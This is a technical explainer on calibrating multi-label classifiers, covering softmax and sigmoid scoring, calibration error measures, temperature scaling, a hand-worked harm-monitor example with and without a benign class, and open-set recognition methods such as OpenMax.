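# Calibration of jointly scored multi-label classifiers and the role of a benign class

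## From label scores to calibrated probabilities

A classifier is a model that picks labels for an input, such as a photograph or a chat message, from a list called the label set. Most classifiers also give each label a score between 0 and 1, and people use these scores as probabilities. A website might hide every comment that scores above 0.9 for "threat" and send those between 0.5 and 0.9 to a moderator. Calibration is the agreement between the scores and how often the labels are correct. If the classifier is well calibrated, about 80% of the comments that score 0.8 for "threat" are threats.

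Many label sets include a catch-all class for inputs that fit none of the other labels. It is called "background" in image recognition, "none of the above" in multiple-choice tests, and "benign" or "safe" in harmful-content classifiers. Adding or removing this class can change the probabilities of all the other labels and what those probabilities mean. The effect depends on the rule that turns raw scores into probabilities and on whether the model processes the labels one at a time or all together.

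### Softmax and sigmoid

In a single-label task, exactly one label is true of each input. A handwritten digit, for example, has one correct label from 0 to 9. In a multi-label task, any number of labels may be true, including none. A news article can be about both sport and money, about sport alone, or about neither.

For each label $i$ the model computes a raw score, the logit $z_i$, which can be any real number. Single-label classifiers usually turn logits into probabilities with the softmax, where $K$ is the number of labels:

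$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Every label appears in the denominator, so the probabilities sum to 1 and one label can gain only if others lose. Multi-label classifiers usually apply the sigmoid to each logit separately:

$$p_i = \sigma(z_i) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_i}}$$

For three labels with logits 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while the sigmoid gives 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50. The sigmoid values sum to 2.11, which is fine if several labels can be true at once.

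The two rules are closer relatives than they look. Multiply the top and bottom of the sigmoid by $e^{z}$ and it becomes

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{e^{z}}{e^{z}+e^{0}}$$

which is a softmax over two entries, one with logit $z$ and one with its logit fixed at zero. The second entry stands for "not this label" and gets the remaining $1-p$. Fixing it at zero costs nothing. As Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, point out, adding the same constant to every logit leaves a softmax unchanged, so a two-way softmax with logits $a$ and $b$ always equals $\sigma(a-b)$.

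So the sigmoids can already give every label a low probability, which a plain softmax over the same labels cannot do. If the three logits are all lowered by 10, to −8, −9 and −10, all three sigmoids fall below 0.001. The softmax still returns 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, because it depends only on the differences between logits.

More training data does not cure this. Suppose a network learns a multi-label task through a softmax, counting each true label of an input as a separate training example. With unlimited data, as Ullah and Zhang (2024), in *Labels in Extremes*, explain, its output for label $j$ approaches

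$$\frac{P(Y_j=1\mid x)}{\sum_i P(Y_i=1\mid x)}$$

where $Y_j$ is 1 if label $j$ applies to the input $x$. With only two labels, an article that certainly concerns both sport and money gets 0.5 and 0.5. So does an article with a 2% chance of concerning each. The division removes exactly the information a user would need to tell that probably neither label applies.

### Joint and independent scoring

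Scoring is joint if a label's probability can depend on which other labels are on the list, and independent otherwise. The softmax denominator is one source of joint scoring. Adding a fourth label with logit 2 to the list above lowers the first three probabilities to 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05, although their logits are unchanged. All three shrink by the same factor, so their ratios stay the same.

The other source is earlier, inside the model. Some models read the text and all the candidate labels in a single pass, so the presence of one label can change another's logit. GLiClass, a family of compact text classifiers, works this way. *Chinese-Jev* (2026) describes it as allowing interactions between text and labels and among the labels. *Opir* (2026), a safety classifier, uses the same design. With such a model, even the ratios between label scores can change when the list changes. Using sigmoids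 does not remove this dependence, because $\sigma(z_i)$ is computed from $z_i$, which already depends on the list.

| | Softmax over the list | A sigmoid for each label |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads each label separately | Joint, through the denominator; ratios between labels stay fixed | Independent |
| Model reads all labels together | Joint, through the denominator and the logits | Joint, through the logits |

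Classifiers process labels together mostly for speed. *SCX Router* (2026) explains that a model that closely examines each pair of text and label needs more computing with every added label, while a model that encodes text and labels separately needs little computing but captures less of how they relate.

### Labels supplied at run time

These differences matter most in zero-shot classification, where the user supplies the labels along with the text and those labels may never have appeared in the model's training data. A common method uses a model trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another. The software pairs the text with a sentence built from each label ("This example is sports"), and the model scores how strongly the text entails that sentence.

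The widely used zero-shot tool from Hugging Face can process those scores in two ways. By default, it scores the labels jointly by putting all their entailment scores through one softmax. With its multi-label option on, it uses the same model to score each label independently, with a two-way softmax between "entails" and "contradicts".

A user in the thread *Different results than Inference API* classified the text "i like eating cheese" with the labels "art" and "war" under the default setting, and "art" scored 0.64. That leaves 0.36 for "war", and a gap of less than 0.6 between the two logits is enough to produce this split. The score is reasonable as a comparison of the two labels, but the user had taken it as a measure of whether the text was about art. Another user replied that this was normal behaviour and recommended the multi-label option.

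Independent scoring removes the forced choice between labels, but it does not make the scores accurate. In the forum thread *New pipeline for zero-shot text classification*, one poster complained that the independent mode gave many scores above 0.9. The reply was that picking the right label out of $K$ is much easier than judging each one from its name alone, and that users might have to find a workable threshold by trial and error.

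Another solution is to add a catch-all class. With a third label such as "something else" on the list, the softmax can assign the probability for a sentence about cheese to that label. The catch-all's logit plays the same role for the whole list as the fixed zero in a sigmoid plays for one label, but the model computes this logit, from training or from the wording of the label. If the logit is badly placed, it distorts every other probability on the list.

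Comparisons of zero-shot models seldom measure calibration. *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) tested 38 models on 22 datasets, including language models given all the options at once in a multiple-choice prompt and older models that scored each label separately. The best model reached 0.72 on macro F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and counts every class equally. The two headline measures, F1 and accuracy, depend on which label scores highest, so a model could assign that label 0.51 or 0.99 and get the same result.

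### Kinds of calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, worked with the weakest of the common definitions, top-label calibration. It concerns only the label with the highest probability. If $\hat{Y}$ is that label and $\hat{p}$ its probability, then

$$P(Y=\hat{Y}\mid \hat{p}=p)=p \quad \text{for every } p$$

Class-wise calibration makes the same demand of every class, including those that lose:

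$$P(Y=c\mid p_c=p)=p \quad \text{for every class } c \text{ and every } p$$

For a multi-label task, the condition becomes $P(Y_c=1\mid p_c=p)=p$ for each label $c$. It looks almost the same, but here several $Y_c$, or none, can equal 1 for one input.

A stricter requirement is that the probability of the whole set of labels be right. Henning, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* why this is unworkable for long lists of labels. Their medical dataset has 8,930 possible codes, so a classifier that gave 0.99 to the correct decision on every code would give the correct set a probability of only about $10^{-39}$.

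Calibration of each label does not guarantee calibration of the winner. Ullah and Zhang construct a case with two equally common inputs:

| | Label 1: true probability | Label 1: score | Label 2: true probability | Label 2: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Second input | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Label 1 always scores 0.7 and is true 70% of the time on average, so it is calibrated. Label 2's score always equals its true probability. A system that acts on the highest-scoring label will choose label 2 for the first input, where its score of 0.9 is correct. For the second input, it will choose label 1, which scores 0.7 but is true only 60% of the time for that input. Choosing the highest score therefore selects the cases where label 1's score is too high.

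Calibration also doesn't make a score right for each individual. *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a group of patients to whom a calibrated model assigns a cancer risk of 0.6. Sixty percent of them have cancer, but everyone in one half of the group could have it and only 20% in the other half.

### Measuring the error

To check calibration on real data, researchers sort predictions into bins by stated probability and compare each bin's average with the share of its cases that were true. A reliability diagram plots the second quantity against the first. Perfect calibration lies on the diagonal, and an overconfident classifier's points fall below it at the high end. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

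$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{share true in } B_m-\text{average stated probability in } B_m\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is a bin, $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in it, and $n$ is the total number of predictions. The table shows the calculation for ten invented articles, one label ("sport"), and three equal-width bins.

| Bin | Stated probabilities | Is it sport? | Average stated | Share true | Gap | Weight | Weight × gap |
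|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 | no, no, no, no | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Middle | 0.45, 0.50, 0.50, 0.55 | no, no, no, yes | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| High | 0.85, 0.95 | yes, yes | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.14, and most of it comes from the middle bin. (Ten predictions are far too few for a real estimate; one different outcome would move the middle bin's share by 25 points.)

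The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

The Brier score for the ten articles is 0.094. A model minimises its expected Brier score by giving the true probability for every input, so the score depends on how well the model tells cases apart as well as on its calibration. ECE and the Brier score can therefore rank classifiers differently. Three of the ten articles are about sport, so a classifier that answered 0.3 every time would have an ECE of zero but would be useless for identifying the sport articles. Its Brier score would be 0.21, more than twice the current classifier's.

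### How easy negatives hide the middle

Suppose the same classifier also handles 990 easy negatives, recipes and weather reports that are not about sport, and gives each a score of 0.01 for "sport". They all land in the low bin, where the gap is now about 0.01. The middle bin still has a gap of 0.25, but its weight has fallen from 0.4 to 0.004. The ECE drops from 0.14 to 0.011, and the Brier score from 0.094 to 0.001. The scores and labels of the original ten articles haven't changed, and an article that scores 0.50 still has a one-in-four chance of being about sport.

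In 2024, Ullah and Zhang found that measuring calibration over every label can hide large errors in classifiers that choose among thousands or even millions of labels. In EurLex, a collection with 3,956 labels, each document has about five, so nearly every decision is an easy negative. A classifier called Renee had an ECE of 0.05 over all the labels, which looks almost perfect, but 9.25 over the five highest-scoring labels for each document.

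One remedy is to compute the error on only the top few labels, but this requires choosing how many. *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers* (2025) instead computes the error for each class and gives more weight to classes with more positive cases. This keeps rare species from dominating the average, but the error for each class still includes the easy negatives.

Henning and colleagues instead split each label's predictions at 0.5, sort each side into bins of roughly equal size, and average the gaps without weighting by bin size. Unweighted averaging helps even on its own in the sport example, where the mean of the three gaps is 0.13 for the ten articles and 0.12 after the 990 easy ones are added. The new bins are also less sparse. On a collection of news articles with 103 topics, 73% of equal-width bins contained ten predictions or fewer, compared with 22% of the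 new bins.

They also object to the common practice of pooling all the labels before binning. If "sport" is true 80% of the time when its predicted probability is 0.6, and "money" is true 40% of the time at the same predicted probability, an equal mix of the two looks perfectly calibrated. This falsely reassures a reader who cares about one of the labels.

Henning and colleagues used their own calibration measure to detect side effects that F1 misses. On the news collection, training the network on extra examples of rare topics raised macro F1 from 67.8 to 68.7 but increased the calibration error from 7.8 to 9.4 percentage points. Focal loss, a training rule that gives less weight to cases the network already gets confidently right, raised macro F1 by the same amount and cut the error to 5.4 points. Two large language models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, had lower F1 and worse calibration than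 the small fine-tuned networks, even with retrieved examples in the prompt. Henning and colleagues call the calibration of language models on multi-label tasks an open challenge.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest common repair leaves the network unchanged and divides all its logits by one number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax or sigmoid. Engineers choose $T$ on held-out examples so that the probabilities fit the known answers as well as possible. A value above 1 makes overconfident probabilities less extreme without changing the ranking of the labels. Guo and colleagues used this method to reduce ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% for a 110-layer image network on a task with 100 classes. It is still used for multi-label work, though better methods now exist. For example, *SRCWDNet* (2026), a network for labelling aerial and satellite scenes, fits one temperature for all its sigmoids and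 then a separate decision threshold for each class. On 65 tabular datasets, Berta and colleagues found temperature scaling statistically no better than leaving the scores untouched, as measured by log-loss (a penalty on low probabilities for the true class). Their own method, which can also adjust each class and the relations between classes, beat every alternative they tried. Temperature scaling also can't correct the middle bin of the sport example, because a sigmoid score of 0.50 has a logit of zero, which stays zero when divided by any temperature. Platt scaling, the older method behind it, can correct that bin because it also adds a constant to the logit.

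## A small monitor worked by hand, with and without a benign label

Suppose a monitor checks messages to a chatbot for three harms: violence, self-harm and fraud. A user writes "This traffic is killing me", which is harmless. The model gives violence a logit of 1.0, self-harm 0.0 and fraud −0.5. If the label set also includes a benign class, that class gets 4.0. Assume for now that the model processes each label separately, so adding the benign class doesn't change the three harm logits.

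| Label | Logit $z$ | $e^{z}$ | Softmax without benign | Softmax with benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 1.0 | 2.718 | 0.629 | 0.046 |
| Self-harm | 0.0 | 1.000 | 0.231 | 0.017 |
| Fraud | −0.5 | 0.607 | 0.140 | 0.010 |
| Benign | 4.0 | 54.598 | not listed | 0.927 |

The two columns of probabilities are linked by a simple formula. Let $S$ be the sum of $e^{z}$ over the harms, here 4.325, and let $z_b$ be the benign logit. Write $p_i$ for the probability of harm $i$ with the benign label listed, $p_b$ for the benign probability, and $q_i$ for the probability of harm $i$ without the benign label. Then

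$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{S+e^{z_b}},\qquad 1-p_b=\frac{S}{S+e^{z_b}},\qquad q_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{S}=\frac{p_i}{1-p_b}$$

For violence, 0.046133 divided by 0.073398 is 0.629. This is the ordinary formula for a conditional probability: $q_i$ is the probability of harm $i$ given that the message contains one of the listed harms. (It assumes that exactly one label is true of each message.)

The same formula appears in the theory of choice. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) recounts that R. Duncan Luce proposed it in 1959. When items are removed from a list, the probability of choosing each remaining item should equal its original probability divided by the total original probability of the items that remain. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) gives an equivalent condition, that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. The monitor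 meets this condition, since violence is 2.72 times as probable as self-harm in both columns.

### A calibrated answer to the wrong question

If 10,000 messages all receive these four logits and the probabilities with the benign label are calibrated, about 461 messages are violent, 170 concern self-harm, 103 are fraudulent and 9,266 are harmless. Among the 734 harmful ones, 63% are violent, so the three-label monitor's 0.629 is also calibrated as the probability that a message is violent given that it is harmful. But an alarm that fires when this probability exceeds 0.5 would fire on all 10,000 messages and be wrong about 9,539 of them.

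A higher threshold may not help, because the three-label score can rank messages in the wrong order. Here are two more messages with invented logits:

| Message | Violence, self-harm, fraud, benign logits | Violence without benign | Violence with benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How was your weekend?" | −3, −8, −8, 5 | 0.987 | 0.0003 |
| A threat to kill someone and then oneself | 6, 5, 0, −2 | 0.730 | 0.730 |

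The greeting scores higher than the threat because its violence logit, though low, is well above its other two harm logits, while the threat's violence logit is close to its self-harm logit. Any threshold that flags the threat therefore also flags the greeting.

### Why temperature scaling cannot replace the missing class

The three-label monitor looks overconfident about the traffic message, so an engineer might try temperature scaling. Dividing the logits by 2 lowers violence from 0.629 to 0.481, and dividing them by 10 lowers it to 0.362. As the temperature rises further, all three probabilities approach one third, so the violence score never falls below 0.333, although the correct value is 0.046. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that raising the temperature makes a classifier more uncertain in a very general sense. In this monitor, though, the uncertainty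 is only about which harm is present, because the three probabilities still sum to 1 and leave nothing for "no harm".

Fitting the temperature on better data has the same limit. The usual fit needs a correct label for every example, but a harmless message has no correct label on a list of harms. Mattei and Loureiro describe another method, which picks the temperature at which the classifier's average confidence equals its accuracy. No temperature can do this on the 10,000 messages above, because "violence" is correct 4.6% of the time and the top probability of a three-label softmax averages at least 33%.

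Guo and colleagues also tested more flexible repairs. Vector scaling gives each label its own multiplier and added constant, and matrix scaling lets every logit influence every other. Both can make the probability of violence arbitrarily low, but they still apply a softmax over the same three labels, so at least one harm gets a probability of a third or more. They can also change which label ranks first. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only method of this linear kind that never changes the top label.

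Changing the temperature can reorder messages, even though it keeps the order of labels within each one. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives an example in which one input's top probability falls from 0.576 to 0.411 as the temperature rises from 1 to 3, while another's falls only from 0.512 to 0.428, so the two inputs swap places. But the new order still depends only on the gaps between the listed logits. Suppose a real threat had the same three harm logits as the traffic message and a benign logit of −4. With the benign label, violence would score 0.626 for the threat and 0.046 for the traffic message, but without it the two messages would get identical scores at every temperature.

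### What a fitted benign score can do

With a benign label, the softmax answers two questions and multiplies the answers:

$$p_i=(1-p_b)\,q_i,\qquad 1-p_b=\sigma(\log S-z_b)$$

The factor $1-p_b$ is the probability that the message contains any listed harm, and $q_i$ divides that probability among the harms. For the traffic message, $\log S$ is 1.464, so the probability of harm is $\sigma(1.464-4)$, or 0.073.

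The simplest benign score is a constant. *Background Splitting* (Mullapudi, Poms and colleagues, 2020) used one in an image classifier, so that the class probabilities could sum to less than 1 and the remainder went to the background. A constant of 4.0 in the monitor would leave the traffic message's scores unchanged and give the threat in the table above a 0.91 probability of containing some harm.

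Adding a constant to a finished three-label model is riskier. It works only if the harm logits are lower for harmless messages than for harmful ones, and three-label training does nothing to ensure this. A softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the greeting's logits could have been 97, 92 and 92 instead of −3, −8 and −8 and given the same probabilities. Mullapudi and colleagues trained their network with the constant in place, so training pushed every class's logit below that constant on background images.

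Alternatively, the model can learn to compute a benign logit for each message. It can then use positive evidence, such as the wording of a greeting, but it needs examples that cover the range of harmless messages users send. Mullapudi and colleagues chose a constant because they expected the background to be too large and varied for this.

Engineers can also correct a learned benign logit after training by adding a constant to it. Suppose only 2% of messages with the traffic message's logits turn out to be harmful, where the monitor's probabilities imply 7.3%. Raising the benign logit from 4.0 to 5.36 fixes this. Violence falls from 0.046 to 0.013, and the ratios between the harms stay the same. (A change in prevalence calls for the same kind of correction.)

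A shared temperature works poorly here because it changes both factors at once. At a temperature of 2, the traffic message's total probability of harm rises from 0.073 to 0.317, and the harms also move closer together. *Estimating Classification Confidence Using Kernel Densities* (2022) reports that, in a classifier of virus proteins, using one temperature for all categories improved the calibration of the catch-all category, "Other", but worsened that of categories such as HTJ, which needed the opposite adjustment. Giving each category its own temperature allowed much better fits.

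The right benign logit also depends on the number of harm labels. If the monitor gained 20 more, each with a logit of 0, the benign probability of the traffic message would fall from 0.927 to 0.692, because each new label adds 1 to $S$ even if it is irrelevant to the message. An engineer who adds labels therefore has to refit the benign logit.

### The same logits under sigmoids

With a sigmoid for each label, the traffic message scores 0.731 for violence, 0.500 for self-harm, 0.378 for fraud and 0.982 for benign. The violence score is 0.731 whether or not "benign" is on the list. (A network trained with sigmoids would probably learn much lower harm logits for such a message. The numbers show what the rule allows, and are not typical scores.)

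If "benign" means "none of the listed harms", these scores contradict each other. A message can't be both violent and free of violence, so a 0.731 probability of violence leaves at most 0.269 for "no harm". In general, if $h_i$ is the probability of harm $i$,

$$\max\Bigl(0,\;1-\sum_i h_i\Bigr)\;\le\;P(\text{no listed harm})\;\le\;1-\max_i h_i$$

These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. They hold however the harms are related, and each can be reached. The upper bound is reached if every message about self-harm or fraud is among the 73.1% that are violent. The lower bound, which is 0 here, is reached if every message has at least one harm. For instance, self-harm could be present in all of the 26.9% of messages without violence, since its probability is 0.5.

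The upper bound gives a quick test that uses only logits. Because $1-\sigma(z)=\sigma(-z)$, the benign score is within the bound only if

$$z_i\le -z_b\quad\text{for every harm } i$$

A benign logit of 4.0 therefore requires every harm logit to be −4.0 or lower. The traffic message's harm logits are 1.0, 0.0 and −0.5, all above that limit. The sigmoid rule does not enforce the condition, whereas a softmax meets it automatically because its probabilities sum to 1.

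One way to avoid the contradiction is to drop the separate benign score and calculate it from the harms. If the harms were independent, the probability of none would be the product

$$\prod_i(1-h_i)=0.269\times0.500\times0.622=0.084$$

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, used this formula to give object detectors a background probability they lacked. They then divided all the probabilities by their total so that they summed to 1. For the traffic message, this division would reduce violence from 0.731 to 0.432 and "no harm" from 0.084 to 0.049. It suits objects that belong to a single class, but it would miscalibrate calibrated scores in a monitor where several harm labels can be true at once.

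The product also magnifies small errors. If a detector gives a score of 0.01 to each of 80 classes, the product is only 0.45, even though no class looks likely. Penquitt and colleagues therefore calibrated the class scores before multiplying them. They used isotonic regression, which replaces each score with an observed frequency and never maps a higher score to a lower frequency.

However, labels can each be calibrated without being independent. For two harms, the probability of neither is the product of the probabilities that each is absent, plus the harms' covariance, which measures how much they occur together. For violence and self-harm alone, the product is 0.134, but if self-harm occurred only in violent messages, the true probability of neither would be 0.269. The product therefore overstates the probability of harm when harms tend to occur together and understates it when they tend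 to exclude each other.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested the same independence assumption on AI agents, whose reliabilities engineers often multiply. Two agents running the same model were far from independent, since both failed in 90% of the tasks where at least one did. Bhardwaj et al. also point out that the lower bound is often uninformative. In the monitor, it is 0 whenever the harm probabilities sum to 1 or more. It is useful when all the harms are unlikely. With harm probabilities of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, the probability of "no harm" must lie between 0.96 and 0.98, so the independence assumption hardly matters.

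### When listing a label moves the logits

The harm logits have stayed fixed so far, but they may change in a model that processes all the labels together. Suppose that listing "benign" lowers the violence logit from 1.0 to −1.0 and the self-harm logit from 0.0 to −1.5, and leaves the fraud logit at −0.5. The sigmoid score for violence then drops from 0.731 to 0.269.

Under the softmax with the benign label, violence now gets 0.007. The renormalisation formula no longer recovers the score from the shorter list, since dividing by $1-p_b$ gives 0.307 and the three-label monitor gave 0.629. Fraud is now the most probable harm, and the odds between violence and self-harm have changed from 2.72 to 1.65. A model whose logits are hidden can be tested by scoring the same message with two lists and comparing the odds between labels that appear on both. If the odds differ, the logits changed. Such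 changes have been measured in hosted decision models.

The test cannot detect a shift that changes all the harm logits equally. If listing "benign" lowered all three by 2, the odds between them would stay the same, and so would the result of the formula. The softmax output would be the same as if the harm logits had not changed and the benign logit had been 6.0. Sigmoid scores would show the shift, since violence would again fall from 0.731 to 0.269. In either case, a threshold or temperature fitted with one list of labels may be wrong for another.

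A model that reads "benign" jointly with the harm labels could also learn to lower the harm logits whenever it raises the benign one, which would avoid the contradiction between 0.731 and 0.982. It would have to learn this from its training data.

### Two meanings of "benign"

Whether the scores contradict each other also depends on what "benign" means. It may mean that none of the listed harms is present, or that the message resembles ordinary, acceptable content. If "ordinary" describes only how a message looks, a politely worded threat can be both ordinary and violent, and scores of 0.982 and 0.731 can both be right.

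*LlavaGuard* (2024), a safety classifier for images, uses the "no listed harm" meaning. Its training includes policies that exempt a category. When an image falls in an exempt category, the explanation is that some people might find it inappropriate but it is safe because the policy allows it. LlavaGuard's instructions, which *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) reprints, also include the category "NA: None applying". By contrast, *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines safe content without reference to a list, as "generally considered safe across most scenarios". *SingGuard* (2026) makes benign content one of the eight main divisions of its taxonomy but lets an operator apply only part of it. If the operator leaves out fraud, a fraudulent message breaks no active rule but still isn't benign under the taxonomy.

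If "benign" means "no listed harm", the correct benign probability depends on the policy. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) applied five policies to the same 62 pairs of images. The share rated unsafe rose from 0% under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest, which prohibits even a picture of a couple embracing. A calibrated model's average benign probability would therefore have to fall from 100% to 41%. A model that gave each image one fixed benign score could match at most one of those two averages.

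The two meanings of "benign" differ most clearly when content contains a harm that isn't on the list. Suppose someone posts a stranger's home address and urges others to visit. The monitor has no label for invasions of privacy, and its logits are −5 for violence, −6 for self-harm and −4 for fraud. It might give benign a logit of 4 if it has learned that the label means "no listed harm", but −4 if it has learned that the label means "ordinary content".

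| Meaning of "benign" | Rule | Violence | Self-harm | Fraud | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No listed harm | Softmax | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.999 |
| No listed harm | Sigmoids | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| Ordinary content | Softmax | 0.147 | 0.054 | 0.399 | 0.399 |
| Ordinary content | Sigmoids | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

If the benign label means "no listed harm", a high benign score is correct and the monitor raises no alarm. Better calibration would only make it miss such posts more reliably, and the remedy is to add a privacy label. If the label means "ordinary content", the sigmoids correctly give every label a low score, because the post is neither ordinary nor any of the three harms. A system could send such cases to a moderator. The softmax cannot show that no label fits, because its probabilities must sum to 1, so it gives fraud 0.399. An alarm that fires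 when any harm passes 0.5 would miss the post, but one that fires when the benign probability falls below 0.5 would catch it and probably report it as fraud.

What a model learns "benign" to mean depends on its examples as well as its definitions. In the survey *Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift* (2025), learning with a background class means that the training data include examples of the content to be rejected. If the monitor's training data include posts of home addresses labeled "benign", the model will learn to score such posts as benign. If the data include no such posts, the score depends on whether they look more like the model's harmful examples or its harmless ones.

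Some guard models recognise harms they were not trained on. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a model trained without prompts from four randomly chosen risk topics. The model could still classify prompts on those topics as unsafe, which suggests that it had learned features shared by many kinds of harmful request. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ProGuard*, trained a guard model specifically to do this. Their model reads the list of harm categories as part of its input, and they randomly deleted categories from the list during training. When the correct category was missing, they rewarded the model for recognising a risk outside the list and suggesting a name for it. This discouraged the model from treating unlisted harms as safe.

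A benign label that means "ordinary content" can cause false alarms, because harmless messages can be unusual too. A page of chess notation or a poem in a rare dialect may get a low benign score. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a prompt classifier whose harmless training examples cover both meanings of the label. For every harmful subcategory, its developers wrote harmless counterparts with the same topic and vocabulary but a legitimate purpose, to teach the model where each listed harm ends. They also added 17 categories of generally harmless prompts to reduce false alarms on everyday content.

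## Image recognition with a background class

Image recognition researchers have long studied classifiers that receive inputs outside their label set, a problem called open-set recognition. If a network has learned only the ten handwritten digits and receives a letter, its softmax still divides all the probability among those digits.

Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021), in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition*, distinguish two reasons for rejecting an image. It may be ambiguous, like a scrawl halfway between 1 and 7, or it may belong to no known class. Low confidence is a good sign of ambiguity but a poor sign of an unknown class. Their example is a linear classifier that separates bicycles from airplanes. Its confidence grows with distance from the boundary, so it classifies an unfamiliar object far from the boundary on the airplane side as an airplane with high confidence.

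The survey gives a formula for this danger, called open-space risk. Let $f_k(x)$ be 1 where the classifier accepts an image $x$ as class $k$ and 0 elsewhere. Then

$$R_O=\frac{\int_O f_k(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_k} f_k(x)\,dx}$$

where $O$ is the space far from any training example and $S_k$ is that space plus the area around the examples of class $k$. The ratio is the share of the class's territory that lies far from anything the classifier has seen. The airplane side of a straight boundary goes on forever, so nearly all of it is open space.

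### Thresholds on the top probability

The simplest remedy is to reject any image whose highest probability is below a threshold. The false positive rate is then the share of unknown images that the system accepts as some known class, and the correct classification rate is the share of known images that it accepts with the right label. Researchers usually set the threshold to give a fixed false positive rate, such as 1%, and report the correct classification rate at that threshold. Squaring every probability would change neither rate, so these results measure how well the scores separate known from unknown images, not calibration.

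A threshold works if the network spreads its probability over many classes when it sees an unknown image, but networks often fail to do this. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) trained a small network on MNIST's handwritten digits and then gave it characters from the Devanagari script. The network assigned most of these characters a high probability of being one particular digit. With a threshold that let through 1% of the Devanagari characters, it accepted and correctly labelled only 8% of the digits.

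Ofer Matan and colleagues had noticed in 1990 that a class can win the softmax with a weak logit if the other logits are weaker still. As Dhamija and colleagues recount, Matan's group added a constant to the denominator:

$$S_c(x)=\frac{e^{l_c(x)}}{e^{\alpha}+\sum_{c'}e^{l_{c'}(x)}}$$

Here $l_c$ is the logit of class $c$. If every logit is well below $\alpha$, every probability is low. The group regarded the constant as an extra output meaning "none of the above", which makes it an early version of the fixed benign score in the hand-worked monitor.

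### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, built an "unknown" score without training on any unknown images. Their method, OpenMax, replaces the softmax of a finished network. For a network with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it works as follows:

1. For each class, average the logits of all the training images that the network classifies correctly. The average for hammerhead sharks has high values for other sharks and low ones for baseballs.
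2. Measure how far each of those images lies from the average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the 20 largest distances. The fitted curve converts the distance of a new image into a probability that it is an outlier for that class.
3. For a new image, compute this outlier probability for the ten highest-scoring classes and convert each one into a weight $\omega_i$ between 0 and 1. Likely outliers get low weights. The reduction is strongest for the top class and fades out by the tenth.
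4. Multiply each logit $v_i$ by its weight, and give the amount removed to a new class, "unknown", whose score is $\hat v_0=\sum_i v_i(1-\omega_i)$.
5. Apply a softmax to the 1,001 scores. Reject the image if "unknown" wins or if the winning probability is below a threshold.

If three classes have logits 8, 5 and 2, the softmax gives them probabilities of 0.950, 0.047 and 0.002. Weights of 0.4, 0.7 and 1 reduce the logits to 3.2, 3.5 and 2, and "unknown" gets the sum of the amounts removed, 4.8 + 1.5 = 6.3. The new probabilities are 0.040, 0.054 and 0.012, with 0.893 for "unknown". The weights also reverse the order of the first two classes, which temperature scaling cannot do.

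Bendale and Boult proved that OpenMax limits open-space risk, measured in the space of logits. They tested it on 80,000 images: 50,000 ordinary ones, 15,000 from categories that ImageNet had dropped, and 15,000 "fooling" images, which people can't recognize but networks label confidently. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than a softmax with the best threshold. It tended to miss unknown classes that were close variants of known ones, since their logits have almost the same pattern.

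### Training a background class

A background class is an extra output that the network learns from images outside the known classes. Object detectors have long used one, because most of the regions they examine contain no object of interest. The method relies on the background images used in training being representative of those the network receives later. Dhamija and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had formally tested the method on kinds of images missing from the training background.

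A varied background is hard to learn as a single class. The last layer of a softmax classifier is linear, so training pushes images with the same label towards similar features, which a flat boundary can separate from the rest. Mullapudi and colleagues expected this to cause trouble when the background label covers wolves, traffic lights and soup, which have little in common except that they are not among the known classes. Dhamija and colleagues made the related objection that all background images have to end up in one region of the feature space, even those that closely resemble a known class. For example, if the known classes are digits and the background is letters, the letter l has to be grouped with the other letters and kept away from the digit 1.

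Mullapudi and colleagues give the background a constant score, so the network doesn't have to learn such a region. Their method, Background Splitting, also divides the background during training. A model already trained on ImageNet sorts all the training images into its 1,000 categories, and the new network learns to predict these categories alongside its real labels. The categories have to be coherent, but their names don't have to be accurate, and one named "European fire salamander" contained owls.

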